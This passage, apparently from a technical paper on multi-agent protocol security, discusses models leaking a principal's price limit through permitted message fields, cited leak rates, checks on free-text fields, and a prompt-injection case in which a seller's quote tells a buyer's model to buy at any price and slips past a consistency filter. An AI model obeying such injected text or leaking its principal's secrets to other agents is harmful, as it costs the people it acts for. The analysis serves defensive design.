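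A permitted message can also reveal a secret. The protocol accepts any value for `done`, so Bob's model could send a valid Buy in which `done` is "accepted, though we would have paid 20". Sally would then know Bob's limit for next time. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured leaks of private data in systems where one model coordinates others. Messages between the agents leaked data in 68.8% of cases, compared with 27.2% for the final output. The rate may differ between agents that are not part of the same system, but the result shows that models do not reliably keep secrets out of messages to other agents.

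Bob's principal could close this gap by allowing only a fixed set of values for `done`. That is harder for fields that need free text, such as a delivery note or a complaint. In Kekatos and colleagues' evacuation example, the structured cargo field looks harmless and only the written description mentions ammunition, so they add a separate check that reads the text. Because this check can misinterpret language, they let it report uncertainty so that a guess does not count as a definite violation.

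Incoming text can carry instructions that a language model may follow, a risk that hardly exists for an ordinary program. A Quote from a dishonest seller could tell Bob's model to buy immediately at any price. Kiko's receive-check would pass the message if its values did not contradict the history, and the model would then read the instruction. In the AgentDojo replays, most of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no harmful tool call, and the rest led to calls whose arguments were all legitimate. For Bob, the equivalent of such a call would be a Buy at the excessive price the seller actually quoted. The filter would send it because every value in it would have a source in his history. A separate spending limit would stop the purchase only if the price exceeded the limit.
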